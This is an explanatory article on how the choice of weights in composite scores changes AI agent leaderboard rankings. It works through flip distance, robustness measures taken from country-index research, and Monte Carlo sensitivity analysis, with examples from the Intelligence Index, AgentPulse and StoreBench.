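# Composite weights and the rankings on AI agent leaderboards

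## What a composite score is and where its weights come from

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in several steps, calling tools and running code. *AgentPulse* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026), a framework for scoring agents, uses much the same definition. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts at them. Terminal-Bench 4.0, for example, has 66 tasks that an agent must do by typing commands into a terminal, and an attempt succeeds only if the result passes that task's automatic tests. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks agents, or the language models inside them, by their scores.

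Many leaderboards rank by a composite score, which combines several metrics into one number, usually as a weighted average, after putting them on a common scale. Each metric or benchmark in the score is a component, and the share it gets is its weight.

A composite score helps people choose one agent when benchmarks disagree about which is best. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that runs its own tests of AI models, released version 5 of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations. Six models led at least one of them. Kimi K3.1 Pro had the best score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but finished 12 points behind the overall leader, Claude Opus 5.5. To combine such results into one ranking, someone has to decide how much each evaluation counts.

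### The formula

For an agent *a* and *n* components, the composite score is

S(a) = w₁x₁(a) + w₂x₂(a) + … + wₙxₙ(a), with w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = 1.

Here xᵢ(a) is the agent's score on component *i* and wᵢ is that component's weight. Adding the scores only makes sense if they share a scale, such as 0 to 1. The rule that converts them to that scale is called the normalisation.

Take two invented agents and three invented metrics, each a success rate:

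| | Coding | Research | Office work | Composite, weights 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 | Composite, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Agent B | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

With half the weight on coding, A scores 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.57. B scores 0.25 + 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.55, so A ranks first. With equal weights, the same six measurements give B 0.57 and A 0.53, so B ranks first. This is a rank flip, a change in the order of two agents caused by a change in how their scores are combined.

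When there are more than two agents, the usual measure of how closely two rankings agree is Kendall's tau. It is calculated by counting the pairs of agents that both rankings put in the same order and subtracting the pairs they put in opposite orders. The difference is then divided by the total number of pairs. Tau ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for exactly reversed ones.

Suppose four agents rank K, L, M, N under one set of weights and L, M, K, N under another. The two rankings disagree on two of the six pairs, K against L and K against M, and agree on the other four, so tau is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. This is low even though the only change is that K dropped from first place to third.

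Tau counts a swap at the top of a leaderboard the same as a swap at the bottom, and on a long list a single swap barely changes it. Fifty agents make 1,225 pairs, so if only the first and second agents trade places, the leaderboard has a new winner but tau is still 0.998.

### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

The Intelligence Index is a good real example because its weights are public. Artificial Analysis's current methodology, for version 5.0.1, divides the index into four categories weighted at 25% each.

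| Category | Evaluation | What it contains | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge Work | AA-Briefcase v1.1 | 91 tasks from simulated multi-week business projects | 15% |
| | AutomationBench-AA | 657 workflows across simulated business apps | 5% |
| | GDP.pdf | 100 tasks on long professional documents | 5% |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | 132 changes to open-source code projects | 15% |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 terminal tasks | 10% |
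| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 research workflows in a terminal | 15% |
| | CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 research-level physics problems | 10% |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 3,000 factual questions | 15% (accuracy 10%, avoiding hallucination 5%) |
| | HLE-Diamond | 1,000 expert-level questions | 10% |

Artificial Analysis has since labeled the index v5.0.2 on pages such as *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, but the index still has nine evaluations. The same page lists a Terminal-Bench 4.1 with the same 66 tasks and updated checking code, which is probably the reason for the new index version.

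Eight of the nine evaluations produce something like a percentage. AA-Briefcase produces an Elo rating, which is calculated from head-to-head comparisons, as in chess. Artificial Analysis converts this rating by subtracting 500, dividing by 2,000 and limiting the result to between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 5.5's rating of 1812, the highest in October, becomes about 0.66.

Sebastian Raschka (2026), who keeps an online gallery of language-model designs, calculates category scores from the published results. For Mistral Large 4, he lists 40.6 for Knowledge Work, 18.9 for Coding, 13.0 for Science and 31.7 for General. The plain average of the four is 26.05, and the official index score is 26.0. The two won't always match this closely, because Artificial Analysis freezes a model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to the index, while the published rating can keep changing. Raschka warns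 against using his category scores to reconstruct the official total.

Each row of such a leaderboard gives the score of an agent configuration, which is a model together with the prompts, tools and control code it runs with. Artificial Analysis holds most of this fixed. For instance, it runs FrontierCode and AA-Briefcase in its own control code, Stirrup. But it varies the effort setting, which governs how long a model reasons before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which costs about ten times as much per task. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, which uses version 5.0.1, Claude Fable 5.2 takes the first three places at three different effort settings. A reader who sees "Claude Opus 5.5" on a leaderboard without its effort setting can't tell exactly which configuration got the score.

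The index also only partly measures agents. GDP.pdf, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, which together carry 30% of the weight, test a language model answering questions without tools.

### AgentPulse's four factors

AgentPulse aims at a different target. Gao and colleagues wanted to capture how agents fare in use as well as what they can do on a test, and they score 50 agents with

AP(a) = 0.35 B(a) + 0.25 A(a) + 0.20 S(a) + 0.20 E(a).

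B is the average of the agent's published benchmark scores. A is adoption, which Gao and colleagues estimate from stars on the code-hosting site GitHub (a kind of public bookmark), package downloads and installs in a popular code editor. S is the tone of forum and social media posts about the agent, as rated by language-processing software. E covers the health of the agent's project, including how many people contribute code and how recently they updated it.

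Adoption has a weight of 25% and is itself made up of GitHub stars (40%), downloads (35%) and editor installs (25%), so stars alone account for 10% of the final score (0.25 × 0.40).

A single factor can account for most of the gap between two composite scores. In the published figures, Claude Code has a composite of 0.602 and OpenAI Codex has 0.464. Their benchmark scores are close, at 0.824 and 0.796, and their sentiment scores are nearly equal. On adoption, Claude Code scores 0.368 and Codex scores zero. Multiplied by adoption's weight of 0.25, that difference accounts for two thirds of the gap between their composites. Codex scores zero because Gao and colleagues found no public repository, package or editor extension to count, which does not mean that nobody uses it. They describe the result as a limit of what they can measure, not a judgment of quality.

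The composite penalizes a missing benchmark score less than missing adoption data. An agent with no published benchmarks receives a neutral 0.5 for B, so 0.175 of its composite is a placeholder. LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, the top two multi-agent frameworks, both score exactly 0.500 on benchmarks and have composites of 0.573 and 0.577.

Gao and colleagues call their main weights "a principled prior, not an empirical optimum". They give benchmarks the largest share, 35%, because they see completing tasks as the most direct sign that an agent does what its makers promise. The other 65% goes to things benchmarks do not measure. They left price out on purpose, since including it would favour open-source agents whatever their ability. Leaving a metric out is also a weighting decision, because it sets that metric's weight to zero.

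### In what sense the weights are arbitrary

Weights are arbitrary in the sense that reasonable people can defend many different weightings, and further testing of the agents cannot show which is best. A weight reflects a judgment about how much something matters, to whom and for what purpose, and test scores do not contain that information. Artificial Analysis and AgentPulse did not choose their weights at random, and some weightings would be plainly unreasonable, such as giving trivia 90% of the weight in an index of coding agents.

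Even equal weights involve a judgment, because someone has to decide what to weight equally. The Intelligence Index gives each of its four categories 25%. If it weighted its nine evaluations equally instead, Knowledge Work, which has three of them, would rise to 33%, and the other categories would fall to 22% each. AutomationBench-AA would more than double, from 5% to 11%. The weights therefore depend on how Artificial Analysis groups the evaluations, and it sometimes changes the groups. In the October revision, it moved GDP.pdf into Knowledge Work and halved its weight.

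Weights can also come from economic data. According to Vyas, who runs a personal page on language-model benchmarks, the Vals AI Index weights sectors by their contribution to US GDP, about $2 trillion for finance and about $360 billion for law, so finance counts more than five times as much as law. The principle is reasonable and the GDP figures are facts, but measuring a sector's importance by its share of GDP is a judgment, and a legal-aid charity choosing an agent has no reason to accept it.

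One could also fit the weights to an outcome. As a related check, Gao and colleagues combined only their benchmark and sentiment factors, leaving out everything that uses GitHub data, and compared the result with GitHub stars across 35 agents. The rank correlation was 0.52, which is decent evidence that those two factors carry information about popularity, but not that 0.35 is the right weight for benchmarks. Someone could search for the weights that predict stars best, but the leaderboard would then rank agents by likely popularity with developers, and choosing that goal is a judgement, like choosing the weights directly.

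By publishing several indexes, Artificial Analysis in effect acknowledges that different readers need different weights. Its Legal Index uses five of the main index's nine evaluations and leaves out the four in the Coding and Science categories, which carry half of the main index's weight. Its Engineering Index uses all four.

Statisticians have already had this argument over rankings of countries. The Human Development Index combines income per head, education and life expectancy, treating them as equally important, as an alternative to judging countries by income alone. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli point out that choosing those three dimensions and treating them as equals are both normative decisions, because they rest on a view of what a good society provides. Saisana and Tarantola (2002) had already warned that weights could be challenged politically, and that simple headline results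 may tempt politicians to draw simplistic conclusions. They advised making the judgements transparent and reading a composite alongside its components.

The standard manual on composite scores is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* by Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2008), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. It grew out of a 2005 OECD working paper and gives technical guidelines for indices that rank countries on topics such as competitiveness, innovation and sustainable development. Researchers in this circle developed most of the methods for testing whether a ranking holds when its weights change. They designed these methods for a few dozen countries and statistics that change slowly, but the arithmetic is the same for agents.

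In 2009, a commission on measuring economic performance and social progress, led by the economist Joseph Stiglitz, complained that the makers of composite indices seldom spell out the values their weights imply. It saw this as a bigger problem than hidden weights. The complaint fits AI leaderboards fairly well. The Intelligence Index publishes its weights, but working out what they imply takes a little arithmetic. In a weighted average, the weights determine how many points on one test make up for a point lost on another, so one point on FrontierCode is worth three points on GDP.pdf. Within AA-Omniscience, accuracy has a weight of 10% and avoiding hallucination has 5%, so a model can offset a twenty-point rise in its hallucination rate with ten more points of accuracy. A law firm that worries about invented case citations might want those two weights reversed.

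## When a change of weights reverses two agents

Whether a new set of weights reverses two agents depends only on the differences between their scores. Subtracting agent B's composite score from agent A's gives

S(A) − S(B) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ,

where dᵢ = xᵢ(A) − xᵢ(B) is A's lead on component *i*, a negative number wherever B is ahead. A ranks first when the sum is positive and B ranks first when it is negative. A change of weights therefore causes a rank flip exactly when it changes the sign of this sum.

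Of the two invented agents from the previous section, A leads by 0.20 on coding and trails by 0.20 on research and 0.10 on office work. A's composite score is 0.02 higher than the other agent's when these categories have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively, and 0.033 lower when the weights are equal.

### Dominance rules out a flip

If A scores at least as well as B on every component and better on at least one, then A dominates B, and no set of positive weights can reverse their order. None of the differences between A's scores and B's is negative, so their weighted sum can't be negative either.

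Conversely, if B is ahead on even one component, giving that component enough weight puts B first. So for any two agents with different scores, either one dominates the other or some weights will reverse them. *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2012) proves this for indices that rank countries. It also points out that dominance does not change under any rescaling that keeps the order of scores within each component. For example, Artificial Analysis could convert its Elo ratings to a 0–1 scale by a different formula, and as long as the formula kept the ratings in order, the same agents would dominate the same others.

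No other agent can dominate one that has the sole top score on a component. So for any two of the six models that led a test in the October Intelligence Index, barring ties for first place, some weights put the first ahead and others put the second ahead. Many of those weightings would be unreasonable, such as 95% on a single test. Readers will want to know how far the published weights have to move to reverse the two models.

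### Two components

With two components the answer is a single number. Suppose A leads by *a* on the first component and B leads by *b* on the second. If the first has weight *w*, the second has 1 − *w*, and A wins when

wa − (1 − w)b > 0, which means w > b / (a + b).

If agent A leads by 10 points on one test and agent B leads by 30 on the other, A wins only if the test it leads on has more than 75% of the weight. If the two leads are equal, the agent that leads on the more heavily weighted test wins.

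The threshold depends only on the ratio of the leads, so leads of 1 and 3 points give the same 75% threshold as leads of 10 and 30. Two agents can be far apart on both tests and still swap places after a small change in the weights.

### Flip distance

With three or more components, many different changes in the weights can produce a tie, so it makes sense to look for the smallest. Flip distance here means the "sign-flip radius" defined in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (Huang, 2026), which is the smallest L1 change in the weights that reduces the leader's advantage to zero. The L1 change is the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights. Because the weights must still add up to 1, any weight taken from one component goes to another, and L1 counts it twice. An L1 distance of 0.25 therefore means that 12.5 percentage points of weight have moved.

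Finding the smallest change takes no special software. Moving an amount *t* of weight from component *i* to component *j* cuts A's lead by t(dᵢ − dⱼ), and it always costs 2t in L1 distance. The cheapest move is the one with the largest difference between dᵢ and dⱼ:

1. Calculate A's current lead, G.
2. Take weight from the component that most favours A and give it to the component that most favours B. Each unit moved cuts the lead by d_max − d_min.
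3. If the first component has enough weight to close the gap, stop. The flip distance is 2G / (d_max − d_min).
4. If it runs out first, continue with the component that favours A next most.

For the invented agents, the gap G is 0.02. Coding favours A most (+0.20) and research favours B most (−0.20), so moving weight from coding to research reduces the gap by 0.40 per unit, and closing it takes 0.02 / 0.40 = 0.05. With weights of 0.45 for coding, 0.35 for research and 0.20 for office work, both agents score 0.555. The flip distance is 0.10, because coding loses 0.05 and research gains 0.05. Closing the gap by moving weight from coding to office work instead would take almost 0.07.

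The fourth step matters when A's best component has little weight. Say A leads by 0.10 and 0.30 on two components with weights 0.6 and 0.1, and trails by 0.10 on a third with weight 0.3. A's overall lead is 0.06. Moving all of the second component's weight to the third reduces that lead by only 0.04. The remaining 0.02 has to come from moving weight from the first component to the third. Each unit moved this way reduces the lead by 0.20, so another 0.10 of weight has to move. The total weight moved is 0.20, and the flip distance is 0.40.

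If A dominates B, no amount of moving will close the gap, and Huang sets the radius to infinity. (Strictly, a pair that ties on some component can reach a tie if all the weight goes there, but never a reversal.)

Huang designed the radius for weights on groups of tasks, such as the code repositories that a software benchmark draws on, rather than for weights on metrics. It measures how much the task mix would have to change before a lead disappeared. The algebra is the same for metric weights, because a success rate over a mix of tasks is also a weighted average. Huang's tests on public leaderboards, which found that close pairs were more often unresolved than reversed, concern the task mix and sampling error.

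A flip distance has no probabilistic meaning, as Huang notes, so a distance of 0.10 is not a 10% chance of a flip. It also doesn't depend on which components the weight moves between. Moving ten points from coding to research adds the same distance as moving ten points from safety to speed, although a user may consider the first a matter of taste and the second unacceptable.

### A worked case: StoreBench

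*StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) tested seven language models on running a simulated online clothing store inside the same control program. Each model made 99 attempts across 11 scenarios lasting 30 to 45 simulated days. The composite score weights business at 70% (growth in the store's net assets, scaled against scripted strategies), reliability at 20% (the average of on-time shipping and returns handled) and continuity at 10% (the share of time periods in which the agent was present).

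They acknowledge that these weights "encode a judgment", and they published the scores under two other weightings as a check. Their conclusion was that the ranking is "essentially stable". Because a weighted average is linear, three weightings are enough to work backwards to the components. Here are three of the seven models:

| Model | Composite, 0.7 / 0.2 / 0.1 | Composite, 0.5 / 0.4 / 0.1 | Business only | Reliability, worked backwards | Reliability, as published |
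|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.587 | 0.655 | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.805 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.552 | 0.608 | 0.440 | 0.720 | 0.719 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.538 | 0.619 | 0.398 | 0.803 | 0.799 |

Gemini 3.8 Flash's business score is 0.440, as shown in the business-only column. The second weighting only moves 0.2 of the weight from business to reliability, and it raises the composite by 0.056. So 0.2 × (reliability − 0.440) = 0.056, which makes reliability 0.720. Subtracting the business and reliability terms from the original composite leaves 0.552 − 0.308 − 0.144 = 0.100, so continuity, with a weight of 0.1, is 1.00. The same steps for GPT-5.6 Sol give 0.803 for reliability and 0.988 for continuity.

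The paper also reports the component scores, and both models have a continuity of 1.000. The small mismatches come from rounding, because the published composites have three decimals and dividing by 0.2 magnifies the rounding error to about 0.005 in reliability. The error in continuity can reach 0.02.

With the printed components, Gemini leads by 0.042 on business, trails by 0.080 on reliability and ties on continuity. Its overall lead is 0.7 × 0.042 − 0.2 × 0.080 = 0.0134. Each unit of weight moved from business to reliability reduces that lead by 0.122, so the two models tie once 0.11 has moved. Reliability then has a weight of 0.31, up from 0.20, and business has 0.59. The flip distance is 0.22. Continuity stays at 0.10, and changing it would not shorten the distance, because moving weight from business to reliability reduces the lead fastest.

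A separate calculation from the published composites gives the same result. Gemini leads by 0.014 when reliability has a weight of 0.20 and trails by 0.011 when the weight is 0.40. A straight line between those points crosses zero at a weight of 0.312. With the worst possible rounding in either calculation, the crossing lies between about 0.30 and 0.32.

A shop owner who cared a lot about late parcels could easily put 31% on reliability, and would then prefer GPT-5.6 Sol to Gemini. GPT-5.6 Sol already has the higher pass rate in the paper, with 19% of its attempts clearing the benchmark's threshold against 15% of Gemini's.

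But Raghuvanshi and colleagues are right about the rest of the table. The seven models make 21 pairs, and in 20 of them the higher-ranked model is ahead on both business and reliability. Continuity is 1.000 for all seven, so it doesn't affect their order. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol are therefore the only pair that any positive weights can reverse, and trying two alternative weightings happened to find that reversal.

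Qwen3.8-Max narrowly dominates GPT-5.6 Sol, leading by 0.067 on business and 0.006 on reliability. If GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.010 higher on reliability, Qwen3.8-Max would no longer dominate, and a change of weights could reverse the two. But the reversal would take a weight of about 0.85 on reliability and 0.05 on business, a flip distance of about 1.3 out of a possible 2. Losing dominance therefore barely matters when the rival's advantage is tiny, and a count of dominated pairs can make a ranking look more fragile than it is.

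Dominance also guarantees only the order of two agents, so a lead can still shrink when the weights change. By default, Huang ignores leads under two percentage points, and a second version of the radius measures how far the weights must move to reduce a lead to such a margin instead of to zero. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best model on StoreBench, dominates Claude Opus 4.8 and leads it by 0.032. Moving 30 points of weight from business to continuity, where they tie, would cut that lead to 0.02. Gemini's 0.014 lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is under the margin even without a change of weights.

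StoreBench's ranking of human experts against DeepSeek-V4-Pro also depends on the weights. The humans scored 0.708 and the model 0.700. The humans were much more reliable (0.944 against 0.852) but made slightly less money (0.599 against 0.614). Moving a little over seven points of weight from reliability to business closes the gap, and with 78% on business the model comes first. The main weakness of this comparison, though, is how the human results were selected. The human score uses one selected result per scenario and seed, and a few of those replaced an earlier attempt. Scoring the earliest completed attempts instead gives the humans 0.656, which puts them behind DeepSeek with the weights unchanged.

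### How much of a whole ranking survives

Flip distance describes one pair of agents. To judge a whole ranking, Foster, McGillivray and Seth used a slightly different notion of how far weights can move. They choose a number ε between 0 and 1. Every weight must keep at least a share 1 − ε of its published value, and the remaining ε of the total weight can be divided among the components in any way. If three components have equal weights and ε is 0.25, each weight can fall to 0.25 or rise to 0.5. At ε = 0 only the published weights are allowed, and at ε = 1 any weights are allowed.

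A comparison is robust at a given ε if none of the permitted weights reverses it. There are infinitely many of these, but only the corners need checking, meaning the cases where all the freed weight goes to one component. The worst corner for the leader is the one that gives it all to the rival's best component. If A is the leader's advantage at the published weights and B is the rival's largest advantage on any single component, the leader's advantage at that corner is (1 − ε)A − εB. This stays at or above zero as long as ε is no larger than

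r = A / (A + B).

Foster and colleagues measure robustness with r, which they set to 100% when the leader dominates. For Gemini against GPT-5.6 Sol, r is 0.0134 / (0.0134 + 0.080), or about 14%. At that value reliability has a weight of about 0.31, close to its weight at the flip distance. The two measures differ because Huang's flip distance takes weight only from the leader's best component, while r takes it from all of them in proportion.

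They applied it to the Human Development Index for 2004, when it was still a plain average of its three components. (The index has since become a geometric mean, but the method still works on the logarithms of the scores.) Three pairs of countries show the range:

| Higher-ranked country | Lower-ranked country | Lead | Rival's best component | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Sweden | 0.006 | none | 100% |
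| Iceland | United States | 0.012 | living standards, by 0.031 | 27.9% |
| Ireland | Canada | 0.006 | health, by 0.037 | 14.3% |

Australia and Ireland lead their rivals by the same margin, but no change of weights would reverse one of these leads, and the other is easily reversed. Iceland's lead is twice as large as Australia's but much easier to reverse. Most leaderboards show only the gap between composite scores, which is a poor guide to whether the order would hold under other weights.

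In an earlier version of the paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) reversed the ranking of Ireland and Canada by moving ten points of weight to health, five from each of the other two components. By the flip distance calculation, about nine points are enough if they all come from living standards, where Ireland's lead is largest.

Across all 177 countries, about 70% of the 15,576 pairs were fully robust, and about 92% had an r of at least 25%. The top of the ranking was less robust. Of the 45 pairs among the first ten countries, only 4 were fully robust and 20 had an r of at least 25%. Norway's first place over Iceland had an r of 19.5%, and Japan's place above the United States had an r of 0.7%. The percentages for the full list are higher because it contains many pairs of countries that are not close. People who read agent leaderboards mostly compare neighbours near the top, so the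 top-ten figures are the better analogy.

The share also varies enormously between indices. The 2009 version found these proportions of fully robust pairs:

| Index | Components | Fully robust pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 1998 | 3 | 73.2% |
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 3 | 69.8% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 2 | 47.4% |
| Index of Economic Freedom | 10 | 6.5% |
| Environmental Performance Index | 6 | 4.2% |
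| Environmental Performance Index | 10 | 1.5% |

The three versions of the Environmental Performance Index use the same data and give every country the same composite score. They differ only in whether the underlying measures appear separately or already averaged into groups. Foster and colleagues show that having more components does not in itself make a ranking more fragile, since copying a component and splitting its weight between the copies leaves every r unchanged. Fragility depends on disagreement between components, which averaging them into groups hides.

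With exactly two components, the share of fully robust pairs equals (τ + 1) / 2, where τ is Kendall's tau between the two components' rankings. StoreBench effectively has two components because continuity is the same for all seven models. The other two, business and reliability, agree on 20 of 21 pairs, so τ is 0.90 and the share is 20/21. With more components, the share can be no higher than the formula gives for the two components that agree least. For the 2004 Human Development Index, the lowest τ was 0.55, so at most 78% of pairs could have been fully robust.

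This makes StoreBench's stability a little less impressive, because its reliability score is itself an average of on-time shipping and returns handled. A model that is ahead on the average may be behind on one of the two, so weighting them separately could reverse more than one pair. For the same reason, an index of nine quite different evaluations, like Artificial Analysis's, will probably have few dominated pairs among its leading models.

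### Counting the weights on each side

Both r and the flip distance describe the nearest weights that cause a reversal, but not how common such weights are. According to *Robust multidimensional welfare comparisons* (Athanassoglou, 2013), Permanyer, another researcher on country indices, proposed measuring the proportion of permitted weights that favour each alternative. Permanyer did not explain how to calculate it, and Athanassoglou supplied a formula.

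One of Athanassoglou's examples has four components with equal weights. The first alternative scores 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the second scores 4, 3, 2 and 1.5, so the second leads by 2.625 to 2.5. It still wins with 91% of the permitted weights at ε = 0.1 and about 69% at ε = 0.25, even though its r of under 5% suggests a very fragile lead. Its share falls to 54% only when every possible weighting is allowed. He proved that the original leader's share can never rise as ε grows.

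By the same calculation, Gemini's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is less secure. At ε = 0.25, Gemini wins under about 84% of the permitted weights. If all possible weightings count equally, it wins under only 34%, and GPT-5.6 Sol wins under most of them. Gemini's lead depends on business having most of the weight, which is not the case in most possible weightings.

The relevant figure depends on which weights are worth considering. Permanyer (2012), in *Uncertainty and robustness in composite indices rankings*, studied how quickly the possible rankings diverge as the set of permitted weights widens. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, argued that earlier robustness tests gave too little guidance on which alternative weights to try, and proposed a way to choose them.

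Agreeing on limits for the weights is often enough to settle which of two agents ranks higher, without agreeing on exact weights. Foster and colleagues allow for this by checking only the corners of the restricted set of weights. Suppose everyone agrees that business should get at least two thirds of the weight in StoreBench. Gemini's worst case is then two thirds on business and one third on reliability, and it still wins by about 0.001. If the minimum for business drops to 60%, Gemini's worst case puts 40% on reliability, in which case GPT-5.6 Sol wins by about 0.007.

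## Testing many weightings at once

Flip distance and r deal only with the weights. Leaderboard makers also decide which tests to include, how to put the scores on one scale and how to combine them. Uncertainty analysis varies all of these decisions together. A computer rebuilds the ranking thousands of times, with a different set of reasonable choices each time, and records each agent's rank.

In *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment of composite indicators* (2005), Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre proposed testing many weightings at once as a check on country indices. They applied it to the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations ranking of countries based on eight components, including patents, electricity use and years of schooling.

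### The procedure

1. List the choices behind the composite score. For an index of AI agents, these usually include the set of tests, the treatment of missing scores, the normalisation, the weights and the rule for combining the components.
2. Give each choice several plausible options, or a range with a probability distribution over it.
3. Draw one option at random for every choice, and throw out combinations that make no sense. Multiplying scores together instead of adding them, for instance, doesn't work if the normalisation produces negative numbers.
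4. Recalculate every agent's composite score and rank the agents.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 a few thousand times and keep every ranking.

This is a Monte Carlo method, which estimates something by repeating a calculation with random inputs. The choices have to vary together because two changes that barely affect the ranking separately may reshuffle it when combined.

*Sensitivity analysis*, a chapter in the manual for the index-building software COINr, warns that analysts can't simply "run" a sensitivity analysis, because the results depend on what they decide in the first two steps, and those decisions take more thought than the computing.

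More runs give more precise results. If an agent comes first in half of all possible draws, 100 runs will usually estimate that share to within 10 percentage points, and 10,000 runs to within one point. When every choice has a short list of options, a computer can also try every combination. *Applied Sensitivity Analysis of Composite Indicators with R* (Saisana, Münnich and colleagues, 2008) used both methods for a Knowledge Economy Index of European countries, the United States and Japan. There were 5,850 combinations, made from five versions of the missing data, five normalisations, two weighting methods and 117 options for which component to leave out (one of 116, or none). Sampling the same options in 10,240 runs gave almost the same spread of ranks as trying every combination.

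### Reading the results

The simplest summary is a rank interval, usually from the 5th to the 95th percentile of an agent's ranks. The COINr manual gives intervals for an index of 51 countries. Switzerland came first in every run. Estonia, officially 22nd, had an interval of 12 to 25. Portugal, officially 27th, had an interval of 15 to 27, so its official rank was about the worst it received in the test.

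The average shift in rank describes a whole ranking with one number. For each agent, take the difference between its official rank and its new rank, ignoring the sign, and average these differences over all agents. The OECD handbook ranks 23 countries on the Technology Achievement Index by three rules for combining components, all with equal weights:

| | Adding | Multiplying | Pairwise comparison |
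|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| South Korea | 5 | 16 | 9 |
| Singapore | 8 | 18 | 12 |
| Belgium | 14 | 9 | 17 |
| Average shift from adding, all 23 countries | | 3.0 | 1.7 |

A geometric mean multiplies the components, so a very low score on any of them pulls the total down sharply, and South Korea had tiny figures for royalties and internet hosts. Pairwise comparison takes two countries at a time and gives each component's weight to the one that scores higher, whatever the size of the lead. The average shift was 3.0 places, but South Korea fell 11 and Singapore 10, while four countries didn't move.

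The most useful summary of the top of a leaderboard is often the share of runs in which an agent comes first. In the Knowledge Economy Index, for example, Finland came first in 47.8% of runs. In stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis, a method from operations research, this share is called the first-rank acceptability index. It isn't the probability that the agent is best, and it depends on which other agents are on the list. If a developer enters a near-copy of the leading agent, the two will split the first places, and the leader's share will fall even though its performance hasn't changed.

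The same method also averages the weightings under which each agent wins. In the invented example from the first section, A is better at coding and B at research and office work. If every possible weighting counts equally, A comes first under a third of them. The average weighting under which A wins is 61% coding, 17% research and 22% office work. For B, it is 19% coding, 42% research and 39% office work. Buyers can compare these averages with their own priorities, which is more helpful than knowing that A won a third of the time.

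### What counts as a plausible weight

The analyst has to say which weights the computer may draw, and there are four common ways of doing this.

One way to choose the weightings is to ask a panel. Nardo, Saisana and colleagues (2005), in *State-of-the-Art Report on Simulation and Indicators*, asked 20 people at their institute to weight the eight components of the Technology Achievement Index by two methods. Each person first divided a budget of points among the components, then compared the components two at a time on a scale from 1 to 9, and a calculation turned those comparisons into weights. The same people gave different weights under the two methods, and the points budget produced more even ones. In each run, the computer picked one person and used all eight of that person's weights. Drawing the weights separately might have produced combinations that none of the 20 would defend. A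 panel provides real opinions, but 20 colleagues at a research institute may not want what the users of an index want.

Another way is to vary the published weights within a fixed band. COINr can add random noise to each weight, for example up to 25% of its value in either direction. In the Intelligence Index, FrontierCode's 15% would then range from 11.25% to 18.75% before rescaling to a total of 100%, and GDP.pdf's 5% would range from 3.75% to 6.25%. This tests whether the published weights are precise enough, but not whether GDP.pdf deserves three times its weight, because that value falls outside the band.

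People who can't agree on numbers can often agree on an order, such as coding first, research second and office work third. To sample weights that respect an order, a program draws a random set of weights, sorts them, and gives the largest to the most important component, the next largest to the second, and so on. If all ordered weightings are equally likely, the top component of six gets 41% on average and the bottom one less than 3%. This greatly overstates the preference of somebody who only meant that coding matters a bit more than the rest.

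The Dirichlet distribution, which researchers have also used to resample the weights of AI benchmarks, produces random weights that are never negative and always add up to 1. In its simplest form it has one setting, α, and the weights average out equal. To draw from it, take a random number from a gamma distribution with shape α for each component, then divide each number by their total. At α = 1, every possible weighting is equally likely. Larger values keep the weights closer to equal. With *n* components, the standard deviation of each weight is

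√[ (1/n)(1 − 1/n) / (nα + 1) ].

For six components, the average weight is 16.7% and the top of the fraction is 5/36, or 0.139. The bottom is 7 at α = 1, 31 at α = 5 and 61 at α = 10:

| α | Typical distance of a weight from 16.7% (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 percentage points |
| 5 | 7 percentage points |
| 10 | 5 percentage points |

The setting α = 1 is quite extreme, though it sounds neutral. With six components, nearly one draw in five gives a single component more than half of the total weight, which few makers of such an index would consider reasonable. An analyst can instead centre the Dirichlet distribution on the published weights by multiplying each weight by a constant and using the result as that component's α. A larger constant keeps the draws closer to the published weights.

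The choice between these methods can decide the answer. Here is how often A beats B, calculated exactly, under six definitions of a plausible weighting:

| Weights drawn from | A comes first |
|---|---|
| Dirichlet, α = 1 | 33% |
| Dirichlet, α = 5 | 22% |
| Dirichlet, α = 10 | 14% |
| Dirichlet centred on 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2, constant of 10 | 64% |
| 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2, each within ±25% | 86% |
| Coding at least as heavy as research, research at least as heavy as office work | 86% |

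The six test scores are the same in every row. B wins at equal weights, so A's share falls towards zero as the draws concentrate around that point. A wins at 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2, so its share rises towards 100% as the draws concentrate around those weights. The centre of the distribution matters at least as much as its width. The claim that an agent "ranks first under 86% of weightings" therefore means little without a description of how the analyst drew the weightings.

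### Which choice matters most

Uncertainty analysis measures how far the ranks spread, and sensitivity analysis divides that spread, usually measured as variance, among the choices that cause it. Y is the result of one run, such as an agent's rank or the average shift in rank, and X₁, X₂ and so on are the choices. Each choice gets two indices.

The first-order index is

Sᵢ = V[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / V(Y),

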